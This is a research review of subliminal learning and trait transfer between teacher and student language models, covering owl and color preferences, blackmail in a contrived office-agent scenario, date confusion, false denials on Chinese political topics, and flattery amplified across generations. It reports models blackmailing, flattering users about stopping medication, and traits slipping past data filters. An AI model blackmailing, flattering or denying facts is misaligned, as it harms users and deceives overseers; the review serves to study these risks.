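Most studies check only whether a student acquires its teacher's own trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) also measured changes in every alternative trait. For example, they trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favorite colors and recorded how training changed each student's probability of answering with each color. They did the same for cities and animals, using five models and several kinds of data, for 30 sets of conditions in total.

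Students moved toward groups of related traits in all 30. For example, a student of an emerald-loving teacher could gain more liking for green than for emerald. The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, and some other trait gained more in the remaining 678. Transmission was still far from random, because only 30 cases would be expected to favor the teacher's trait if every trait had an equal chance.

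Vermilion, a bright red, is the most striking example. The table compares a student of a teacher that favors vermilion with a control student. The gains are averages of log probability, converted here into multiples.

| Answer | Average log gain | Probability multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10.89 | 54,000 |
| Scarlet | 6.21 | 500 |
| Vermilion | 0.16 | 1.2 |

Early in training, the student models' preference for each shade of red increased by about the same amount. The increases for red and scarlet then became larger than the others and remained so. Students of a teacher with a preference for crimson also ended up with a larger increase for red than for crimson.

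This is close to what attraction theory predicts, because different starting points lead to the same form, the basic color. It resembles Claidière and colleagues' example of color words, in which people share a typical red but no typical crimson. Attraction theory also requires shared leanings, and the groupings were moderately similar across the five models, with typical correlations between pairs of models of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colors and 0.46 for animals.

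But a simple return to the base model's favorite color does not explain the pattern. Before training, the model in the color experiment gave blue 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colors. Early in training, blue became less likely for students of 29 of the 30 teachers, and for the student of the vermilion-loving teacher, most of the gain in probability went to red. A Bayesian prior doesn't explain this either. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains probability according to how well it predicts the data, whatever its prior. With enough data, the hypothesis "my teacher loves vermilion" should therefore gain the most, even if red remained the more probable answer.

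The bias more likely comes from how the model represents colors. If the vector for vermilion mostly pushes a model toward reds in general, a student that learns this vector will favor red. Zhao and Zhong tested this by adding each teacher's vector to an untrained model. The vectors' effects correlated with the pattern of transmission at 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for measures based on token entanglement. These correlations don't establish the cause.

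Not all errors lead to a more basic form, either. Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, which isn't a more typical animal than the wolf. To show that red is an attractor, researchers would need to train at least one more generation. They would have to find that students trained by the vermilion-loving teacher's student still prefer red, and that students of a red-loving teacher don't drift toward vermilion.

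### How accurate the copying is

Blank and colleagues provide the best evidence for copying. They gave teachers random steering vectors with no recognizable meaning, and students learned those too. Shared leanings toward particular content would not produce that result. The owl preference meets Boudry's test of whether a message is new to its receiver, because the teacher determines which animal the student prefers. However, the student supplies everything it knows about owls, much as people who recognize a crooked star supply the regular shape.

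It is hard to say exactly how much of a trait survives one step. If a prompted GPT-4.1 teacher always names its favorite, the 60% and 12% rates imply that at least 48/88, or about 55%, of the difference survives. At that rate, less than 0.3% of the difference would remain after ten generations, but Vo and colleagues still found the owl preference at that point in their own lineages.

A student model may pick up the subject of its teacher's preference without picking up the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them, then asked the students which animals they loved and hated. The table shows how often the students chose cats.

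| Model | Names a cat as loved | Names a cat as hated |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of cat-loving teachers | 42% | 0% |
| Students of cat-hating teachers | 39% | 20% |

The 20% comes almost entirely from one of three students, which named cats in 60% of its answers, while the others did so in less than 1%. So for cats, students mainly learned the topic rather than the teacher's attitude toward it. The attitude did matter for the color crimson, which 65% of answers named as a favorite when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. A developer who tested only students whose teachers loved the topic would see what looked like accurate copying for both cats and crimson.

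This copying process can transmit almost any direction in a model's activations, but it often reproduces the trait imprecisely. It works best when the teacher and student have the same base model, the student learns through a low-rank correction or from a very large dataset, and the student's later prompts resemble those it saw in training. Feng and colleagues found only weak transmission of number-based traits between different base models. A developer who starts each new model from freshly pretrained weights would therefore prevent most of this transmission, but not transmission through the shared associations of ordinary language that Aden-Ali and colleagues used.

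## Traits that survive filtering of the teacher's answers

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that deleting a teacher's answers that show an unwanted trait, then training the student on the rest, often works surprisingly poorly. The same team had earlier found that Gemini's safety traits came mostly from pretraining and SFT, so SFT data looked like a good place to filter. Subliminal learning can't easily explain every failure, since it usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and filters have also failed when the two had different base models.

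### Swapping answers between two pipelines

Google DeepMind studied three traits, which were date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion. The team measured date confusion, or doubt that the year is 2026, with 800 requests to summarize documents from that year. The blackmail test is a contrived scenario in which a model working as an office agent learns of an affair and can use it as leverage. To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and another model rated the intensity of its reactions from 0 to 10.

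To find out where these traits come from, the team compared the training of Gemini 3 Flash, which shows all three, with that of Olmo 3, which does not. The two pipelines use different base models, questions and answers. Swapping one of these while keeping the others fixed shows whether a trait depends on it.

The team drew 10,000 questions at random from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them with four sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three.

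Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's answers but not on Olmo's, and answers from Kimi and GLM gave much the same result as Olmo's. The base model and questions were the same in these runs, so the difference came from the answers. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's SFT questions to Olmo's, and after that it hardly mattered which model had written the answers. It also depended on the base model, since Olmo's base model showed less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

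Students had lower rates of date confusion than their teachers but higher rates of blackmail, so dilution alone cannot explain the differences.

Olmo didn't blackmail anyone, but this means little by itself because the model almost never noticed that blackmail was possible. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers is more informative because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students but was the least likely to take it.

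### Deleting answers and replacing them

The team then looked for the questions most tied to each trait. For 734 of the 10,000 questions, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one answer involved role-play. For each group, the team either deleted the questions or replaced their answers with the other source's, then retrained the student.

Deleting Gemini's answers to the date questions had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing them with Olmo's answers removed the trait. Using Gemini's answers for only the date questions was enough to produce it. Blackmail showed the same pattern with the role-play questions.

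A weighted average with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose Gemini's date answers push the student toward a confusion rate of 60%, its other answers toward 50%, and Olmo's answers toward 0%. Suppose also that the date answers together have nine times the weight of all the others. These figures give the rates below.

| Source of date answers | Source of other answers | Student's rate of date confusion |
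|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 59% |
| Deleted | Gemini | 50% |
| Olmo | Gemini | 5% |
| Gemini | Olmo | 54% |
| Deleted | Olmo | 0% |

The other answers have little influence until the date answers are removed, and then they determine the outcome. Deleting the date answers removes the most direct evidence about how to behave but adds no evidence for behaving differently. Similarly, a filter for the word "goblin" might leave behind the playful style that led OpenAI's models to use it.

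The two traits differed in how easily other data could produce them. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini answers. Apart from the date questions, no tested group of questions affected date confusion more than its size would predict, but almost every group affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to 89 questions about potentially harmful requests, and Olmo's for the rest, increased blackmail. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that a student that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail.

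### Seven explanations for failed filters

Before running these experiments, the team listed seven reasons a filter might fail. The results are evidence against several of them, though the strength of that evidence varies by trait.

| Explanation | What it proposes | Bearing of the Gemini results |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the student generalizes from them | Still possible |
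| Subliminal learning | The answers carry the trait in patterns with no visible connection to it | Weakened, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| A character learned in pretraining | The data identify the student as Gemini, and it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Weakened in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| A character implied by the answers | The remaining answers suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
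| Gaps in the questions | The questions don't settle how to behave, so the student falls back on pretraining | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Misleading questions | The choice of questions itself produces the trait | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Fixed in pretraining | The trait appears whatever the SFT data contain | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, since other teachers' answers removed them |

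The case against subliminal learning is weaker than it appears from the table, because closely matched base models can also transmit traits through subliminal learning, and two Gemini models might be matched closely enough. Experiments with teachers and students from different companies are a stronger test.

It is also unclear how specific date confusion is to Gemini. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post reported that in a quick test, Google's open Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen did. A separate check with 64 documents found no doubts in several Gemma and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Flash, where Google DeepMind had found the trait. How often the trait appears evidently depends a lot on the test.

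### The same pattern in open models

A replication of the experiments used models that anyone can download, 20,000 questions with the same mix of subjects as Olmo's SFT data, and students from different model families than their teachers.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. A filter removed all 1,011 answers with any trace of negative emotion, but the student still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. A stricter filter removed 1,988 answers and lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both scores were well above that of a control student trained on Llama's answers. Most of the student's reactions were mild, though, and less intense than the teacher's.

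This result differs from Google DeepMind's, where the teacher hardly affected negative emotion. The two studies used different models and training data, so perhaps neither pattern holds for the trait in general.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every trial, and the student was Nemotron 3 Super, a finished chat model from Nvidia. For false denials, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, and the student was the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. The false-denial test used 90 questions on Chinese political topics and measured how many documented facts a model actively denied.

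| Condition | Blackmail | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Same, with related questions deleted | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Same, with another model answering related questions | 8.7% | about 5% |

In the blackmail experiment, the related questions were the 844 that involved role-play. Deleting them had no effect, but replacing their answers with new ones from Qwen3.5-9B removed most of the increase in blackmail. The remaining rate was still about four times Qwen's own 2%. About 22% of the original difference between teacher and student survived training on the full set of answers, compared with 4% after the replacement.

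The false denials were harder to trace because the filter found only four answers on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000. Nearly all of the effect must have come from answers on other subjects, possibly including other political topics. Since there was almost nothing to replace, the experiment added 660 new questions about China. The student's denial rate rose to 48% with Qwen's answers to them and fell to about 5% with answers from the more honest Gemma 3. Here too, training the student on alternative answers worked much better than deleting examples.

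Blackmail did not pass to every student. When the base version of Qwen3.5-9B learned from the same Gemma 4 teacher, it blackmailed in 0 to 1% of 90 trials per condition. Lack of ability seems unlikely to explain why it differed from the Nemotron student, because it engaged with the scenario and used the email tool about as unreliably as Nemotron did. The difference remains unexplained. A test with Llama 3.2 3B is weaker evidence, because nearly half of that student's responses to the scenario broke down into gibberish or stray formatting.

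### DeepSeek's evasiveness about China

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, reported another null result in July 2026. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open American model, and found no sign that the student had become evasive about China. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (username cgorlla), describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

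The test has 152 pairs of similar questions, and in each pair only one question is about China. For example, a question about the Great Leap Forward is paired with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. This separates evasiveness about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim events. Four models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with a set of 96 human scores.

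DeepSeek was 45.45 points more evasive about China than about the matched topics. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* gives the gap as 0.43 for the original GPT-OSS, 0.26 for a version that learned from its own hints, and −1.39 for the version that learned from DeepSeek's. Gorlla writes that every student stayed within one point of its base model, but by Penligent's figures the student that learned from DeepSeek was 1.8 points below its base. Because that student moved away from DeepSeek's behavior, neither account suggests that the trait transferred.

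However, the student saw very little of DeepSeek's writing. When the student made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek gave it a short hint. The student then continued in its own words, and training covered roughly the next 100 tokens. According to Penligent, the data included 220 training prompts and 176 examples of these continuations. The Llama student that learned false denials had imitated 20,000 complete answers on many subjects. It was also a base model with no settled way of answering questions, while GPT-OSS already had one.

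Commenters objected that nobody should expect finance problems to transmit censorship. cgorlla replied that political material was deliberately excluded so the test could detect transfer through unrelated data. That is a reasonable aim, but a null result is more convincing when the same test detects transfer where researchers expect it. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base model such as Qwen, which could provide that comparison.

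The student answered these questions freely before training and still did afterward, so the experiment also does not show how easily training can remove censorship, despite the headline of Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

### Dispositions carried by correct answers

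Such traits can pass to a student even when its base model differs from the teacher's. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained smaller models on the correct answers.

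In the test scenarios, an agent must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the risk.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teachers | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

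Transfer across model families is possible but unreliable. The students' gaps were 88% and 75% as large as the teachers', although the training questions had nothing to do with safety. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite students of those teachers hardly differed. Liu and colleagues also found that hidden traits were much harder to pass between different models than within one.

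Tang and Yen also had students write their own answers while a teacher only scored them. The Granite student avoided harm 33.4% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one. So writing most of its own training text is not enough to explain why CTGT's student did not become evasive. The small amount of data and DeepSeek's limited role are more likely reasons, though nobody has tested them separately.

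As in the number experiments, divergence tokens carried part of the signal. They made up about 2% of the text and included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them from training removed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen, while excluding the same number of random tokens had no such effect.

Asking another model to rewrite the teachers' answers did not remove the effect, and sometimes added the rewriter's own leanings. This is consistent with the success of replacement in the Gemini study, because a rewriter works from the teacher's answer and can keep its reasoning and choice of detail, while a replacement comes from a model that never saw that answer.

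### Traits the student already has

Filters can also fail because the student did not get the trait from the data. Rosser and Lee studied this possibility with a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 and a sample of 25,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. They chose seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

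Rosser and Lee tried to prevent behaviors from re-emerging by removing the examples that seemed most relevant to each one. For nearly every behavior, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet after the 10% that seemed most relevant were removed, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Stripping all the bold formatting from the data also didn't reduce the share of answers that used it.

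The methods did work on a trait that Rosser and Lee had planted. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model ranked highest cut this rate to zero, while random removal left it at 13.94%. Poor detection alone therefore does not explain the failures on the broader behaviors.

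Training on coding problems alone produced political leanings and both-sides answers, but did not increase refusals of harmful requests. Refusal was also the only behavior that filtering clearly reduced, and it returned when Rosser and Lee added the relevant examples to the coding data.

The researchers suspect that most of the other behaviors were already in the model, which had seen instructions and worked reasoning before SFT. Starting its reasoning with "Okay" brought out much of the difference that SFT had seemed to make. But their inexpensive version of SFT produced a usable assistant answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the released model. Some of the changes they measured may therefore reflect how well the model stayed in the assistant role rather than which behaviors it had learned.

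### Why regrowth fits neither theory neatly

The behaviors that Rosser and Lee could not filter out seem to result from attraction, meaning that a student model already inclined toward them develops them from almost any SFT data. Removing particular examples therefore makes little difference. Attraction does not explain date confusion and blackmail in the Gemini study, because the same base model lost both behaviors when it was trained on another teacher's answers.

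Filtering removed the most relevant examples from the teacher's answers, leaving the student much less of the trait to copy, yet the student showed the trait about as often as before. Simple copying does not fit this result, so the student seems to have rebuilt the behavior from related material that was particular to its teacher.

Similarly, someone who reads a novel with a chapter missing guesses the missing events from the remaining text and from what they know about stories. Two readers of the same novel may make similar guesses, but either would guess different events for a different novel.

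Under the two-variant model's 90/30 rule, B answers (those without the trait) lead to A answers (those with it) 30% of the time, whichever teacher wrote them. In the experiments with Gemini and open models, however, the rate after filtering depended on the teacher. The model can be improved to account for this by giving each teacher's B answers their own probability of producing A. Two sets of answers that look equally free of blackmail could then lead to different rates.

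Such a trait can persist only while the training answers contain the material that produces it. If a student learns to blackmail through a tendency to role-play, but its own answers contain less role-play than its teacher's did, the next student has less material from which to learn the behavior.

### The persona selection model

Students may develop a trait from training on related behavior because they infer a character from that behavior. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like.

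Their main evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. Models that learn to write insecure code may also express a wish to harm people, perhaps because a character who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The broad effect disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since following a request is little evidence of malice. Researchers studying GPT-4o's activations found a pattern that matches this effect and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

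The theory offers a simple explanation for why deletion fails. Suppose a student could learn either a Gemini-like character that doubts the date or a neutral one that does not, and both are equally likely at the start. If each of the 9,266 answers that mention no date is just 0.1% more probable from the Gemini-like character, together they favor it by more than 10,000 to 1. Deleting the date answers does not change those odds. But adding 734 replacement answers that are each 2% less probable from the Gemini-like character would shift the odds to about 260 to 1 in favor of the neutral one.

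Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers in the mixture. Google DeepMind considers this mild evidence for a persona explanation, because more data pushed the trait steadily in one direction. The smooth rise fits a gradual blend of characters better than a choice between two, which should make the student switch rather abruptly as the mixture changes. But it fits ordinary generalization from mild examples just as well as it fits a blend.

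Other results are evidence against these traits transferring as a single package. The three Gemini traits responded differently to changes in questions and teachers, and when Rosser and Lee trained only on code, the other assistant behaviors appeared but refusal did not. In the open replication, removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the Qwen student from identifying itself as Gemma, but left its negative emotion unchanged. The emotion therefore did not depend on the student identifying itself as Gemma, though the student could still have inferred an easily upset character from the style of the answers.

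Marks and colleagues think Gemini probably expresses distress during difficult coding tasks because it predicts how a person in the assistant's position would feel. This could explain why a language model expresses distress at all, but not why Gemma passed on more of it than Llama, since both learned from human writing. Explaining that difference requires knowing which characters each company's training favors.

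They also attribute some apparent exceptions to the model's limited ability, just as an author might fail to write a convincing character. That is plausible when a model miscounts letters, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a student doesn't pick up its teacher's tendency to blackmail, it might have inferred a different character, or inferred the same one and acted it badly.

A stronger test would use two traits that rarely occur together in human writing. Researchers could train a teacher to have both, delete every example of one from its answers, and see whether that trait returns in a student from another model family. If students infer familiar characters from the answers, the deleted trait should return less often than one that commonly accompanies the remaining trait. If small choices of wording transmit the trait, as Tang and Yen's results suggest for attitudes to harm, it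 could return even when no familiar character has both.

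## Traits followed over many generations

Most studies of filtering and subliminal learning stop after one student, so they don't show what happens when that student becomes a teacher. A trait that halves in strength each generation is almost gone after ten, but one that halves only once could last much longer. Several studies have now followed traits over more generations.

### An owl preference over ten generations

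Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favor owls, using 90 examples for each. The examples paired general questions, such as what sound the model finds calming, with answers about owls. Each of these teacher models then continued 30,000 short lists of random numbers, and a filter kept only answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on all the lists that passed and then wrote the next 30,000, so only the teachers trained on text about owls.

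The researchers asked each model the twenty animal questions three times, and a program counted the answers containing "owl", "owls" or "owlet". In an audit of 340 answers, a human rater who didn't know which model had written them classified every answer the same way as the program. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across the three lineages, the share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated model never mentioned them.

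The first step differs from the rest because the teachers learned the preference from sentences about owls, whereas every student learned it from numbers. Later steps kept about 90% of the previous rate on average, so extrapolating from the first student would have badly underestimated how long the preference lasts. Retention seems to have risen, from 86% per step between generations one and five to 93% between five and ten. If it had stayed at 86%, the rate at generation ten would have been 14%.

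### What the activation probe measures

Counting owls can miss a leaning that is too weak to change the answer, so Vo and colleagues also looked at the models' activations. They recorded the activations of each teacher and of the untreated model on a separate set of animal questions, and took the average difference as the direction in which owl training moves a model. A student's score is

score = v · (h_student − h_base),

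where v is that direction scaled to length 1, and each h is a model's activations just before it starts to answer. The score measures how far the student has moved from the untreated model along v. For each lineage, the researchers built v from the other two lineages' teachers, so the score reflects what owl teachers have in common and not the quirks of one of them.

In a late layer, the tenth generation's average probe score was 0.575 of its teachers', although the students mentioned owls only about a fifth as often. The probe measures the size of an internal shift, while the count depends on whether the shift is large enough to put an owl ahead of other animals. Mentions rise steeply with the size of the shift, so a moderate loss of shift can cause a large drop in mentions. When the researchers added the tenth-generation students' own shifts to the untreated model, it mentioned owls in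 about 3% of answers at one strength and 21% at twice that strength.

Some of the score may also have little to do with owls. In one lineage that failed to pass on the habit, the students still scored 15 to 18% of their teacher's value, so training on a teacher's numbers evidently moves a student some way along the direction even when its answers don't mention owls.

### Why the owls vanish without the default prompt

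Vo and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt throughout training, then tested the same models with an empty system prompt and with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The probe column gives the students' score as a share of their score with the default prompt.

| System prompt during the test | Teachers' owl answers | Tenth generation's owl answers | Tenth generation's probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
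| Qwen's default | 180 of 180 | 38 of 180 | 100% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 175 of 180 | 3 of 180 | 67% |
| Empty | 144 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 30% |

The students had learned from numbers only under the default prompt, so the simplest explanation is that the habit became tied to it. Schrodi and colleagues removed the prompt from both training and testing, and their students still acquired the trait. The effect apparently depends on whether the training and testing settings match, not on the prompt's wording.

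Even with the empty prompt, the probe score stayed positive on every question. The researchers also added the shift measured in the tenth-generation students under the default prompt to the untreated model under the empty prompt. The untreated model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, whereas shifts from the control lineage had no such effect. The empty prompt therefore doesn't block the trait, but it leaves the students with an internal shift too weak to change their answers. A developer who tested these students only without the default prompt would wrongly conclude that the preference was gone.

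### The lineage that died out

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share mostly wrote words when asked for numbers. Only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed, and its lineage did not pass on the owl habit.

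The small number of examples is enough to explain the failure. When the researchers trained new students on only 444 lists from a successful teacher, owls appeared in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists. These tests used an older set of questions, on which the untreated model mentioned owls in 2.5% of answers.

Two more teachers, with larger LoRA corrections, mentioned owls in 72% and 83% of their answers to the number task. The filter discarded most of those answers, and the teachers' students mentioned owls rarely or not at all. A simple filter can thus work best against a teacher whose trait is conspicuous, because it leaves little of that teacher's data.

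The three surviving lineages are also favorable cases. The researchers fixed one teacher's seed in advance but chose the other two because their pass rates were high. Two of the eight teachers had pass rates below 3%, so a teacher picked at random might well have failed at the first step. The decay was measured for traits that had already reached the first student.

### Slow decay or a floor

The owl rate could be falling slowly to zero, or it could be leveling off at a floor. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve for each possibility to the pooled rates, with t as the generation:

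- decay to zero: 0.57 × 0.91ᵗ
- decay to a floor: 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73ᵗ

The table compares the two curves with the measured rates, in percent.

| Generation | Decay to zero | Decay to a floor | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 55 | 56 |
| 5 | 36 | 32 | about 30 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| 20 | 9 | 23 | not tested |
| 30 | 3 | 23 | not tested |

At generation ten, the curves are three percentage points apart, which is about the sampling error of a rate based on 180 answers. The floor curve fits somewhat better overall, but each generation depends on the one before it, so ten data points from three lineages are weaker evidence than ten independent measurements. By generation 20 the curves would differ by 14 percentage points, so a lineage of that length could probably rule one of them out.

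Even that might not settle the matter, because a trait can fade ever more slowly without having a floor. The probe scores closely follow such a pattern, roughly in proportion to k^−0.11, where k is the generation, so the score falls by about 7% each time the lineage doubles in length. When Vo and colleagues fitted this rule to the first seven generations, it predicted the next three scores to within 0.002. If it continued to hold, the score at generation 100 would still be 0.45 of the teachers' value. Under this rule retention rises toward 1, whereas in the two-variant model it stays constant.

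Retention can rise even if the trait itself doesn't become more stable. Suppose half of the test questions keep 75% of their owl answers at each step and the other half keep 95%. Overall retention then starts at 85% and climbs toward 95%, because the questions with lower retention soon contribute almost no owl answers. In the three lineages, the number of questions that drew any owl answers fell from 15–18 to 6–9. According to the researchers' simulations, most of that drop was consistent with an even decline across questions, but there were hints that some questions kept drawing owl answers longer than others.

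### Seven traits in ordinary text

Roe and colleagues studied traits passed on through ordinary answers and documents, a more usual medium than number lists, and did not filter the trait out of the text. The traits were flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity, a mystical tone they call "bliss", harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. For each lineage, they trained a first model on a small set of examples of the trait, then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. A judge model scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

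In the SFT experiments, the models gave advice on everyday problems, and every generation restarted from the same model. Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training data, bliss lasted for 20 generations without growing. Growth was rare and depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in one lineage that began with 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

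Document training gave similar results. In this setup, which roughly imitates pretraining on web text, the models continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for harmful advice. In the clearest cases, each generation learned from just 30 documents. With 50, the traits held steady or faded.

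Roe and colleagues also repeated SFT settings in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same first model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in 1 of 170. This is partly because some traits appear abruptly. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 18 examples raised the first model's score from just above 5 to above 80, so a retrained first model often had no trait to amplify.

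As traits grew stronger, they also tended to ruin the text. The luckiest model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies or the user's own question. This damage makes runaway traits easier to notice, but it doesn't always occur. Flattering models stayed fluent while they praised users for stopping medication or running up credit card debt.

### Why more data preserves a trait

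A fresh copy of the base model starts without the trait, and a few training examples move it only part of the way toward its teacher. More examples move it further, so less of the trait is lost at each restart. The Beta example leads to the same prediction.

The owl lineages allow a direct check. Vo and colleagues trained students on different numbers of lists from a single teacher.

| Number lists | Answers that mention owls |
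|---|---|
| 1,857 | 1.7% |
| 4,467 | 15% |
| about 19,700 | 53.3% |

The quantity of data matters, but some teachers' numbers also apparently transmit the preference better than others'. A student trained on 4,467 lists from one of the teachers with a larger LoRA correction mentioned owls in only 1.7% of answers.

A larger dataset also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose half of a teacher's answers show a trait and every student reproduces its training data perfectly. With 30 answers per generation, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 27 percentage points over ten generations, in either direction. With 1,000 answers, it would move the rate by about 5. This may be why Roe and colleagues saw their rare cases of growth mostly with small datasets, and why the growth so often disappeared when they made new random choices. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because it would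 produce growth about as often as decay, and decay was much more common. It also doesn't explain the growth of hopelessness well, since that trait grew again in 20 of 30 repeats that kept the first model.

Roe and colleagues used at most about a thousand examples per generation, far fewer than commercial developers do. If the pattern continues at larger scales, ordinary distillation should preserve a trait more faithfully than these experiments suggest but should rarely strengthen it.

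### Why continued preference training strengthens traits

In these setups, traits grew reliably only when DPO continued from the previous generation's weights. In each round, the preferred answers came from the previous generation and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the latest version. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and harmful advice only slightly. Coherence scores usually stayed high, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly didn't grow. In the one exception, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, the score stopped rising after the second round.

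The difference comes from what each method rewards. With SFT, a student has nothing more to learn once it matches its teacher. DPO rewards a wider contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so if the preferred ones show more of the trait, training can push the student past its teacher.

For example, suppose each round of DPO triples the odds that a model mentions a lighthouse, starting from a rate of 2%.

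| Rounds of DPO | Continued lineage | Restarted lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 6% |
| 3 | 36% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 6% |

DPO's penalty for drifting doesn't prevent this, because the reference copy in these experiments was the model at the start of each round. When each round continues from the previous round's model, the reference changes too, so the penalty limits the drift in each round but not the total drift.

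Continuing training without restarts was not enough on its own to make traits grow. Roe and colleagues found no clear growth when they did this with document training. When they repeated SFT settings that had previously made hopelessness grow, it grew in 16 of 30 continued runs and 20 of 30 restarted ones. The deciding factor seems to be the combination of continued training and a contrast with answers that show less of the trait. The contrast can be small, since traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back.

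A company that repeatedly updates a model on user ratings could create the same conditions for flattery, if users tend to prefer flattering answers. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Restarting would also discard any improvements the company wanted to keep.

### Biases that were there from the start

Researchers planted both the owl preference and the traits in Roe and colleagues' study. A bias already in the base model might behave differently, because each restart brings it back. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this with gender bias, using restarted and continued lineages of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

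The models wrote short professional biographies for five rounds. In some lineages they continued a human-written biography from its opening, and in others they wrote a new one after seeing three examples. After each round, the model had to pick each real person's profession from two options. The table shows a gap score based on the squared difference in accuracy between men and women in each profession, so a higher score means more bias. Round 0 is the model after training on human-written biographies.

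| Round | Human openings, restarted | Human openings, continued | New biographies, restarted | New biographies, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

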